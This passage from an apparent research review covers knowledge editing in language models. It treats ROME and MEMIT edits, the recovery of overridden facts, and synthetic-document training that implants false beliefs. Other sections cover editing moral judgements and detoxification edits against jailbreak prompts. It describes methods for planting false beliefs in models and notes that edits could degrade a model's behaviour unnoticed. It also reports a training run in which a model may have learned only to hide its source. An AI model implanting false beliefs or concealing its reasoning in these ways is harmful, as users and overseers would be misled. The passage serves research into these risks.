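Arranging entities in a ring allows the model to infer facts absent from its training data. For example, if entity 9 is one step clockwise from entity 5, then entity 5 is one step anticlockwise from entity 9. Nishi and colleagues left some of these reversed facts out of training to test whether the model could infer them, and also tested chains of several relations.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to give an entity a new neighbour. The edits distorted the vectors of many other entities, and sometimes destroyed the ring. The damage grew with the distance between the old neighbour and the new one. They report that the degree of this "shattering" predicts how much the model's overall accuracy falls.

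Similar shapes exist in real models. In Llama-3.1-405B, the vectors for the days of the week and the months of the year form circles. Nishi and colleagues found comparable distortion after edits to weekdays in smaller Llama models and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. They also found preliminary signs of it for countries and their cities.

Some distortion was unavoidable in the artificial world, because an edit that changes one neighbour contradicts the seven other relations in the same circle. No intact ring could satisfy both the edit and those relations, so the ideal result is as unclear as it is for an edit that places Rome in France. Most real facts also belong to structures much less regular than a circle, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often shattering explains the damage to an ordinary fact about a person.

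Shattering and overlapping keys probably describe the same process. Another entity's output shifts by the overlap between its key and the edited key, multiplied by the gap between the target vector and the old output. A more distant neighbour should require a larger gap, which would shift every overlapping entity more. This would also fit the link Takahashi and colleagues found between damage and the size of the change to the subject's vector.

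### What the edit leaves undecided

Ye and colleagues argue more generally that the edit data do not identify the model, in the mathematical sense that models with different behavior can fit the data equally well. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of every possible text, but an edit specifies the right continuation for only a few texts, such as "Spike Hughes originates from". Two edited models could agree perfectly on these and still give opposite answers to a question about the food of his home city. In their notation, p is the distribution of the edit data and P_θ′ is that of the edited model. Even if KL[p ‖ P_θ′] = 0, meaning that the model fits the data exactly, the data do not constrain its response to a text z for which p(z) = 0.

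Something other than the edit data must therefore determine how the edited model answers new questions. One option is to add the edit's consequences to the data, but someone has to work them out, and this takes more computation. Another is to train a second network to choose good updates, as MEND does, but that network would need examples of well-edited models to learn from. Locate-then-edit methods instead rely on built-in restrictions, such as changing only one layer and only at the subject's name.

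The argument shows that generalization isn't guaranteed. It would apply equally to ordinary training, which also uses a finite amount of text, so it cannot explain why edits generalize worse than other things a model learns. It does explain why small choices in the method can matter so much. Once ROME has its key and target vectors, its formula determines the new weights exactly. However, the choice of layer, token and target vector can vary, and many target vectors can produce the new answer equally well.

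One such choice is the learning rate, or step size, in the search for the target vector. Lowering it was the simple remedy that beat LTI, which adds three groups of constraints to reduce spillover but keeps the usual large steps. Ye and colleagues also compared the lengths of the target vectors for 1,031 edits to Llama-3.1-8B with those of the unedited model's vectors. The lengths were far outside the normal range with large steps but matched it with small ones. They made these comparisons on only one model, but a good part of the subject shortcut appears to come from this setting rather than from editing at the subject's name.

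### Recovering the old fact

If an edit overrides the old fact instead of replacing it, the old fact should be recoverable. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the old facts behind many edits with a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix, in which each zero removes the weight at that position. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits to make the old answer more likely than the new one, while removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original. They then applied it to edits of facts that were not in the training data.

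| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Old answer more likely than new | Top prediction same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

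Without the mask, the old answer was more likely than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask's training included nothing about the facts it restored, so they must have survived somewhere in the model. MEMIT changes several layers, but masking one of them was enough to restore the old answers.

Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then carried this signal to the end of the prompt, while the feed-forward parts of those layers behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the excess attention. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits depended on the weights that the mask removed.

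These results fit the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that one layer can override the others. Together, they conflict with the original account of ROME, in which the edit rewrites the model's record of a fact. They are easier to reconcile with late recall, because the later feed-forward layers that an edit leaves unchanged are a likely place for the old fact to remain, and a question that reaches the subject indirectly may draw on those layers. If edits fail only because they don't reach the later layers, editing those layers too, as IFMET does, should solve the problem. But if edits work mainly by overriding the old fact, a second edit may only override it in one more place.

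Holmov and colleagues also argue that suppression explains why edits fail to spread to related facts, but they did not test related facts. The chat results are evidence against a strong version of the claim, because an edited model that reasons from Philadelphia to cheesesteaks is using the new fact, even if the old one is still somewhere in its weights.

The learning rate may also contribute to the oversized signal. Holmov and colleagues edited their models with EasyEdit, a standard software package whose usual settings include the large steps that Ye and colleagues criticize. An edit with smaller steps might depend less on excess attention and be harder to undo with the same mask. The experiment also did not cover AlphaEdit, MEND or ordinary fine-tuning, which change the weights in other ways and may affect the old fact differently.

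## Do other ways of changing a model's beliefs spread further?

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate a change to a few of the model's weight matrices. Researchers can also state the new fact in the prompt, or train the model further on documents written as if the fact were true. If facts introduced in these ways also failed to change the model's answers to related questions, the problem would probably lie in how language models handle new facts in general, rather than in directly editing the weights.

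Slocum and colleagues compared the three approaches in October 2025 on Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model much larger than those in most editing studies. They measured belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. A deep belief affects tasks that involve it only indirectly, persists through argument and reflection, and has an internal representation like that of ordinary knowledge. "Belief" here is shorthand for this pattern and does not imply that a model believes things as people do.

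### Twenty-four false facts and three ways to implant them

The researchers implanted one false fact at a time from a set of 24, graded by how badly each conflicts with what the model already knows.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | The Berlin Wall was a Western fabrication, and nobody built it until late 1989 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
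| Events before the end of the training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the end of the training data | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The last group is the weakest test because the model had no knowledge of these events, and its answers often matched the false versions even without an edit.

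Each fact came with a description of the altered world that ran to several paragraphs. For example, one egregious fact is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. In the accompanying description, the bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter-cup of vanilla extract.

For the prompting method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best. AlphaEdit accepts only short statements with a subject and an object, so the researchers split each description into single-sentence facts and edited those into the model.

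The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning, or document training for short. A language model first lists kinds of document in which the fact might appear, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents, writes them and revises them. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens, at a cost of roughly $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to train the chat model to predict the text.

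### Questions that never mention the fact

Three tests measured how far each fact spread. The first had the model carry out a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second asked about a consequence of the fact, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The third asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from plausible assumptions, such as the cost of maintaining a bakery's equipment. That cost depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer was consistent with the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

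Prompting and document training both got models to use the facts in these answers, although neither worked as well for egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Prompting also worked well in RippleEdits, where stating the fact in the prompt did best overall.

One of the subtle facts is that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, a discovery the story credits to an invented Dr. Elena Marconi. The researchers asked whether a master's course in finance should teach psychology. The document-trained and prompted models both recommended teaching it and cited Marconi's research. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments on both sides and never mentioned the discovery.

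This example also shows a weakness of the test. For questions about consequences, the judge's instructions counted an answer as fitting the real world if it was consistent with that world and didn't mention the false fact. A model could therefore lose credit for an answer that had no need to mention the fact. Document training makes models mention an implanted fact more often, so some of its advantage may come from these extra mentions rather than from better inference.

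The documents may also have stated some of the consequences outright, since the descriptions they were based on included possible implications. The variety of the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct prompts, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. Replacing invented experts with real ones, or removing them, left the results unchanged.

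Document training doesn't always spread a fact this well. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes using the method at the research organisation Apollo Research, mainly on two open models from OpenAI. One of the biggest difficulties was that a model could recall a fact when asked directly but not use it in its reasoning or actions in later tests. Documents more closely related to the test helped. For a task in the programming language TypeScript, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect, while documents about the rules for revising TypeScript code might work. The paper gives no success rates. Editing studies found the same gap between reciting a fact and using it, so the gap evidently doesn't depend on changing only a few matrices.

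### Doubt, debate and reflection

A prompted model might use a false fact only because it is following the prompt. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues warned each model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked the model to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

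Models often abandoned prompted beliefs but kept most beliefs from document training. In reality, Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against it. After the warning, the document-trained model still replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model gave the true result. The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result, even though the question was directly about the vote.

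Egregious facts were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Document training generally worked less well when the unedited model had given the false answer a lower probability. This prior probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The gravity result fits well with the argument in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. The post also argues that measuring these tendencies is the central problem.

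More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted fact partway through in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that training may never have taught such models to question what they already accept. If so, the result reflects the models' habits as much as the strength of the implanted facts.

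Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the real world, belief in the false facts fell substantially. But a search result describing the false world shifted the unedited model's beliefs about as easily, so this mostly shows how readily the model accepts a source in its context.

The model was far less critical of its training documents. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief only in the egregious facts. When asked about such a document, the model could easily tell that the content was false, but training on the document still implanted the fact. This supports Hase and colleagues' argument that there is little reason to expect a model to revise its beliefs rationally during training.

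### What the internal tests found

Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. They trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe tended to classify the false fact as true and the original fact as false, except when the false fact was egregious. A prompted belief could therefore pass this test even if the model abandoned it when challenged.

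In a second, stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe could tell most of the implanted false facts from true ones. After document training, however, it missed all the false events dated after the model's training cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

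Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have represented the fact as false. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features related to how unusual a statement is. Including true implanted facts reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Why edited models did better in a chat

AlphaEdit's failure is compatible with the success of ROME edits in the chat experiment by Ye and colleagues, because the questions there named the edited subject, which is where a locate-then-edit change acts. A question about a bakery's maintenance costs does not mention the temperature for baking cakes. The model would first have to recall that temperature, and the edit does nothing to make this more likely. Document training changes the model's predictions in many contexts, so the model can recall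 the fact even when the question does not name its subject.

The two studies also differed in what they implanted. Ye and colleagues changed one triple, while Slocum and colleagues had to divide a story into many short statements and found it hard to decide how much context each one needed. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" does not identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect the statement to the rest of the story. If the subject is instead "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment", its key vector also reflects the extra words, and a question that describes the vote differently may produce a different key.

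Several statements about one subject can also compete. Suppose two of them have the same key k but need different target vectors, v₁ and v₂. No matrix can return both. The sum of squared errors

‖W′k − v₁‖² + ‖W′k − v₂‖²

is smallest when W′k = (v₁ + v₂)/2, which may express neither statement properly. AlphaEdit minimizes a sum of this kind, with further terms that limit the change. More compute does not remove the conflict, and Slocum and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they gave AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each statement.

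These explanations fit both results, but neither study tests them directly. Ye and colleagues did not use AlphaEdit in their chat experiment, and Slocum and colleagues used no other locate-then-edit method. A better comparison would be to implant the same single triple in one model with each method, then ask some questions that name the subject and others that do not.

A fact can still spread when it is added by changing the model's weights, even if the change is very simple. Slocum and colleagues repeated document training with LoRA matrices of rank one, which worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. This is not equivalent to a ROME edit, because LoRA normally changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

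The difference also seems to extend to other languages. After training on English documents alone, models answered in line with the implanted facts about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, but AlphaEdit's English edits hardly carried over to Hindi, Chinese or Urdu.

### Mentions in the wrong place

Document training can make a model too ready to use the new fact. After training on an implanted story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy might mention the drug as an example. This counts as spillover even if everything the model writes about the drug is correct.

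Slocum and colleagues reduced such mentions in two ways. They mixed in the ordinary web pages. They also began each synthetic document with a short marker, which they left out of the training loss, so that the model learned to raise the fact mainly when the marker was present. The final models still mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

Højmark and Scheurer removed the marker, and in some experiments the web pages too, because they wanted the fact to affect more of the model's behaviour. The choice that helps a fact reach indirect questions can therefore also bring it into unrelated ones. They also found that models sometimes continued past the end of an answer with random tokens or text resembling a web document. This happened in 2% to 10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b, but almost never with Kimi K2.5.

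### Losing track of what is real

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found a less obvious kind of damage, which they call reality drift. They asked models whether various people, companies and other things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing an AI system with a particular habit, such as promoting itself. Although neither Harry Potter nor the Tyrell Corporation from the film *Blade Runner* was a subject of the training, the average probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability for the Tyrell Corporation rose from 3% to 53%.

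False facts caused the same problem to a smaller extent. The table shows average scores for five false claims implanted in Qwen3-14B.

| Training | Belief in the false claims | Gap between real and made-up things | General ability | Firmness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Documents, on the chat model | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Documents, grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

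The gap is the average probability of "real" for things that exist minus the average for things the researchers invented. To measure firmness, they had the model choose between pairs of items and fitted a statistical model to its choices. The score is the average of

|2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

where P(x ≻ y) is the fitted probability that the model prefers x to y. It is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1, or 100 in the table, if every preference is certain. Document training more than halved it.

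Nutter and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the stage at which the training takes place. A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and further training then teaches it to converse and follow instructions. Training a finished chat model on documents may disrupt what it learned in that second stage. Grafting avoids this by training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting change to the chat model:

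θ_grafted = θ_chat + (θ_base, after documents − θ_base)

Each θ stands for all the weights of a model. Grafting preserved far more of the model's abilities and preferences than ordinary document training did, though it implanted the claims slightly less strongly. Weaker belief does not explain the benefit, because when the researchers stopped ordinary document training early, at a belief score of 84.2, the gap between real and made-up things was only 60.3.

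They also trained a base model on the documents before teaching it to follow instructions. On average, the probability it assigned to made-up things being real was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's. This supports their explanation, although the instruction training was much shorter than a commercial model's.

The marker at the start of each document helped here too, lowering the average probability that made-up things were real from 58.8% to 27.7% in the experiment on AI habits. However, the trained habit also became weaker. Slocum and colleagues used the marker, so their models probably had less reality drift than these figures suggest.

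### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Document training requires a separate run for each new set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Each training example put a fact there, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. They trained the model to predict the document but not the fact. They also included true facts, along with ordinary questions for which the marked part was missing, empty or irrelevant.

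They then tested the model on false facts that were not in the training data. An answer counted as belief only if it used the fact and neither the answer nor the written reasoning cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The first 100 facts produced most of the gain, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1.

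The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. Sutradhar and Roger also tried 50 short false statements from RippleEdits and a fact-checking dataset, including the claim that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. The rate on these statements rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

The prompt-conditioned model used unseen facts in Fermi estimates and questions about consequences nearly as often as models trained on documents about each fact, except for events after the end of its training data. Compared with those models, it cited the prompt more often in practical tasks and was less resistant to argument. When a user objected twice, it kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. It also had less reality drift than the models trained on single facts, scoring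 0.842 for separating real from invented things, where 1 is perfect, compared with their average of 0.620. The original model scored 0.938.

The method may not work as well on larger models. The researchers wanted the model to act on a supplied fact without citing the prompt. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact in about 90% of answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%.

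Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage Qwen3-8B from citing the prompt, rewarding the model when it acted on the fact without ever naming the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate further, to the level of single-fact document training on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the main measure of belief, and the researchers caution that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the source. In one unsuccessful run with a higher learning rate, for example, the model achieved a perfect belief rate while writing almost no reasoning.

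As a check that was not part of the reward, they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal vectors favour at each layer. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after a false fact in the marked position, the original model averaged 0.53 such words. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.01 even before reinforcement learning, about the same as for true facts.

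The check has its own weakness. Training also lowered the average for false statements in an ordinary system prompt, outside the marked position, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The low count for a marked fact may therefore partly reflect a general loss of the signal that a statement in the prompt is false, rather than belief in that particular fact.

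## What happened when researchers edited moral judgements and behaviour?

Researchers can write a moral judgement, such as "cheating is dishonest", as a triple and edit it with the same tools they use for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Several teams have tried to edit moral verdicts, common-sense judgements, refusals, stereotypes and personality. Most edits changed the model's response to the prompt used to make them. The teams tested for generalization in very different ways and disagreed about which effects counted as success and which as damage.

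### Moral verdicts written as triples

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) is a benchmark modelled on CounterFact, with an action in place of the subject, a verb phrase in place of the relation, and a judgement in place of the object. In one edit, for example, cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". GPT-4 wrote 300 specific actions for each of four ethical frameworks, which judge actions by different standards: deontology (rules), care ethics (attention to other people's needs), virtue ethics (character) and utilitarianism (consequences). For every edit, it also wrote ten rewordings of the action, ten rewordings of the verb phrase, and ten prompts about other actions to which the old judgement should still apply.

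The main experiments used GPT-2 XL. The table shows how often each method produced the new judgement, averaged over the four frameworks. SERAC keeps edits in a separate memory and sends relevant questions to a second model. The in-context method puts the new judgement in the prompt along with worked examples.

| Prompt | Fine-tuning of one layer | LoRA | ROME | SERAC | In-context edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
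| As edited | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb reworded | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Action reworded | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

ROME scored between 0.23 and 0.30 on reworded actions in every framework, so the problem is not specific to one theory of ethics. Ripa and Davies attribute it to where ROME makes the edit. They attached each edit to the last token of the action phrase, which is still there when only the verb changes, but a prompt that begins "committing academic dishonesty" instead of "cheating on an exam" does not contain the phrase at all.

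This difficulty seldom arises with factual edits, because their paraphrase tests usually keep the subject's name and most edits also work when an alias is used. A person has a few fixed names, which a model has often seen used interchangeably, whereas an action has no name and can be described in many ways. The right comparison for ROME's 96.4% on CounterFact paraphrases is therefore its 0.79 for reworded verbs, and CounterFact has no equivalent of the test on which ROME scored 0.27.

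Some of the rewordings also change the action slightly. "Bending the rules during an exam" is milder than cheating, and "academic dishonesty" contains the judgement that the edit is supposed to remove, so a perfect score might not be desirable. But LoRA's score of 0.86 suggests that most of the rewordings were close enough in meaning for an edit to generalize to them.

LoRA could also have achieved this by making the new word likely after almost any prompt, which is what the specificity test should detect. Ripa and Davies first checked whether the model's answers about other actions stayed the same, but every method got an identical score. They replaced this measure with the average change in a word's probability,

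E |P′(y | x) − P(y | x)|

where x is a prompt about another action, y is the judgement, and P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the edit. The averages were all between 0 and 0.0027, where lower is better. The researchers warn that both the measure and the prompts are limited, despite these excellent scores. One weakness is that a word with a probability of 0.1% can lose all of it and add only 0.001 to the score.

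Some evidence suggests that the words did have low probabilities. To check the dataset, Ripa and Davies subtracted the new judgement's probability from the old one's in the unedited model. The difference was clearly positive for utilitarianism but close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. They take the absence of negative values as a sign that the edits were suitably difficult. However, a difference near zero also means that the model hardly preferred the old, conventional judgement, so many of these edits did not have to overturn a firm moral view.

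Some of the edits have little to do with morality. One makes the model say that funding wildlife conservation protects "tourism" instead of "biodiversity", and another that making a list of special dates shows "redundancy" instead of "thoughtfulness". The benchmark tests whether the model gives the new word after different descriptions of an action, which is much narrower than testing for a change in moral outlook. It doesn't test consequences, such as whether a student who cheats deserves a lower grade.

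Ripa and Davies chose GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, because they had limited computing resources, and they acknowledge that they tested few models. In a smaller comparison with 30 broad actions per framework, such as "keeping promises", ROME scored 0.47 on reworded actions with Llama-2-7B and 0.30 with GPT-2 XL. The two models scored about the same on reworded verbs. The gap on reworded actions may arise because the larger model represents similar actions more alike. It could also reflect how the models split words into tokens, which differs between them, since the scores seem to give partial credit for individual tokens. When MEMIT made 300 edits at once in GPT-2 XL, it scored 0.93 on the edited prompts, 0.80 on reworded verbs and 0.26 on reworded actions, almost the same as single ROME edits.

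Ripa and Davies infer from LoRA's success that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through a model's weights than factual knowledge is. Their experiment can't show this, because it did not include facts. A simpler explanation is that LoRA is not tied to one token of one phrase, which should help it with any edit whose subject has no fixed name. Their ordinary fine-tuning baseline was also unusually weak. It produced the new answer to only 63% of the edited prompts, whereas fine-tuning one layer succeeded on all edited prompts in the ROME paper, so the baseline's poor generalization is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

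The good results for SERAC and in-context edits are consistent with an earlier experiment that left the model's weights unchanged. In *Revision Transformers*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) stored moral judgements outside a language model called T0. For each question, the system added the most similar stored judgement to the prompt if it was similar enough, and otherwise asked the user for guidance. Without the store, T0's answers agreed with the moral dataset 63% of the time. A store of about 398,000 judgements raised this to 86%, and a selection of about 33,000, chosen in two rounds of simulated feedback, raised it to 91%. The system matches whole sentences by meaning, so it does not need a fixed name for the action, but it still depends on someone having already judged a similar case.

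### Edits of common sense

A study of common-sense judgements gives more direct evidence that an edit depends on particular words. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-2 XL whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" were plausible. Like moral verdicts, such statements have no single right object, since soil can absorb many things. The model scored about 51% at first, so the researchers trained it to label statements true or false, which raised accuracy to 77% on one of their two datasets. They then used MEMIT to correct the remaining mistakes, attaching the edits to the last token of the subject, the verb or the object.

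The researchers tested generalization by replacing one of the three words with a synonym, as in "Dirt absorbs oil". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the physical-events dataset.

| Word replaced by a synonym | No edit | Edit attached to subject | Edit attached to verb | Edit attached to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 21.0 | 27.8 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Verb | 23.5 | 56.8 | 34.5 | 54.4 |
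| Object | 23.3 | 58.7 | 71.1 | 27.9 |

An edit carried over to more than half of the new statements if they kept the word it was attached to. When a synonym replaced that word, the score was only 5 to 11 points higher than without an edit. The second dataset showed the same pattern. This supports the explanation for ROME's low score on reworded moral actions, because the same model gave good or bad results on the same statements depending on which word the edit was attached to.

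Gupta and colleagues also tested reasoning by asking the model about statements that support a corrected judgement. After correcting its judgement that furnishings make noise, for example, they asked whether furnishings are inanimate and whether inanimate objects can make noise. The model correctly labelled 31% of these supporting statements as true before the edits and 31% to 36% afterwards. On the other dataset, it labelled 39% correctly before and 38% to 42% afterwards. These statements are reasons for the corrected judgement, and a person could accept a conclusion without learning the reasons for it, so the test doesn't show whether the model could draw new conclusions from the edit.

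Fine-tuning did better on this test and on synonyms, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. On the first dataset, the version that ran for a fixed number of passes recognized 62% of the supporting statements but kept only about a quarter of those answers. Every supporting statement is true, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also have improved.

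### One edit and a thousand scenarios

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single edit can change a model's moral judgements across many unrelated scenarios. If so, edits to values would spread much further than edits to facts, which seldom change even the model's answers about direct consequences of the edited fact.

The BehaviorBench benchmark contains 1,001 scenarios sampled from existing collections. The first of its three tiers tests whether a model recognizes everyday social norms. The second asks for moral judgements in fairly clear cases, and the third presents dilemmas in which the right action is disputed, such as a family's request that a doctor end a dying patient's life. Some edits change the action the model says it would take in a scenario. For example, a student discussing a group project should share credit with teammates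 instead of exaggerating their own part. Other edits change the model's judgement of an action described in the scenario.

Huang and colleagues edited open models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, in three ways: with ROME, with a form of fine-tuning and with a simple in-context edit. They used only in-context edits on 20 proprietary models, because those models' weights are not public. To look for wider effects, they made one edit and then measured the model's moral accuracy over whole sets of scenarios. Moral accuracy is the share of the model's answers that match the benchmark's labels.

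Edits toward good behaviour raised moral accuracy on several of these sets, and edits toward harmful behaviour lowered it. ROME and fine-tuning generally had larger effects than the in-context edit, the reverse of the ranking in RippleEdits. Editing an action and editing a judgement worked about equally well. Edits affected questions about justice and virtue the most and questions about duties the least. Newer proprietary models, especially those that reason before answering, resisted harmful instructions in the prompt better. The paper shows the changes in accuracy only as bar charts without exact values, so their size is hard to compare with other results.

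It does give exact figures for general abilities. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy before and after edits toward good behaviour, averaged over five edits.

| Test | No edit | ROME | Fine-tuning | In-context edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.2 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| General knowledge (NaturalQuestions) | 33.0 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 33.4 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
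| Whether one sentence implies another (NLI) | 85.2 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

The edits evidently did not seriously damage the model. The arithmetic scores may not be a valid measure, because they are implausibly high for a model of this size that has to reply with only a number, but the other three rows show little change.

Under the paper's definition, an edit should leave the model's response to every other input unchanged, so a shift across hundreds of other scenarios is spillover, even when the model behaves better. Huang and colleagues present this shift as both a capability and a risk, since someone could use it to make a model behave worse without any obvious loss of ability.

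### Could a preference for one answer explain the shift?

Many of the scenarios have only two possible answers, such as "A" or "B", or "wrong" or "not wrong". An edit that makes one answer more likely after any question could change hundreds of judgements without changing any moral view. Factual edits have a similar effect on other questions about the edited subject.

Huang and colleagues chose scenarios with balanced labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50% on two-choice questions. This prevents a complete collapse into one answer from producing high accuracy, but the collapse can still look like a loss of moral judgement. For example, if a model that was right 85% of the time starts to answer "not wrong" to everything, its accuracy drops to 50%.

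A smaller preference for one answer can even raise accuracy. Suppose a set contains 50 wrong actions and 50 acceptable ones, and the unedited model labels too few actions "wrong". It labels 48 of the acceptable actions correctly but only 20 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 68%. An edit then makes "wrong" slightly more likely for every action. The model now labels 40 of each kind correctly, so its accuracy rises to 80%, although it is no better at distinguishing wrong actions from acceptable ones.

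Separate scores for good and bad actions would reveal this pattern. Researchers could also teach the model the same answer word with a question unrelated to morality, then see whether moral accuracy changes just as much. Huang and colleagues report neither control. The stable scores on BoolQ and NLI don't rule the pattern out, because those tests require "True" or "False", and an edit that favours "wrong" or "A" might not affect them.

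The CounterMoral results make it more plausible that the edited model simply favours one answer. ROME usually failed to carry a new judgement from one description of an action to another in that benchmark, so it would be surprising if the same method changed a model's moral outlook on hundreds of unrelated actions. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the benchmarks detect different things. Each edit in CounterMoral introduces its own new word, such as "creativity", whereas most scenarios in BehaviorBench share the same few answers, so even a slight push toward one of them affects results across the benchmark.

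This explanation has limits. The models in BehaviorBench were newer than GPT-2 XL and were trained to follow instructions, so they may generalize better. The benchmark also includes open questions, such as how the model would behave when discussing a group project, and a preference for a letter or a single word can't explain changes in those answers. A broader habit of giving cautious or considerate replies could explain them, and such a habit would be closer to a real disposition. The published results do not distinguish these possibilities.

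### Training a model to refuse

Edits against toxic output are the only ones discussed here that researchers designed to spread widely. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model to refuse one harmful request and have it refuse others as well. They considered ROME and MEMIT unsuitable because a long adversarial prompt has no clear subject for the edit to use.

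Their method, DINM, needs one harmful request, together with a safe and an unsafe response. It first runs the model on both responses and picks the layer where the internal vectors differ most:

ℓ∗ = argmax over ℓ of ‖h_safe(ℓ) − h_unsafe(ℓ)‖

A few steps of gradient descent then change the second feed-forward matrix of that layer to make the safe response more likely. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question. DINM also adds an instruction after each user message to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

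The test set combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Editing raised the average share of safe responses across four kinds of new input from 43.5% to 86.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral-7B. Edits in one category, such as offensive language, also made responses safer in others, such as physical harm.

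The added instruction accounts for much of the improvement. The table shows the share of safe responses on the hardest test, where both the question and the attack were new.

| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Edit only | Both |
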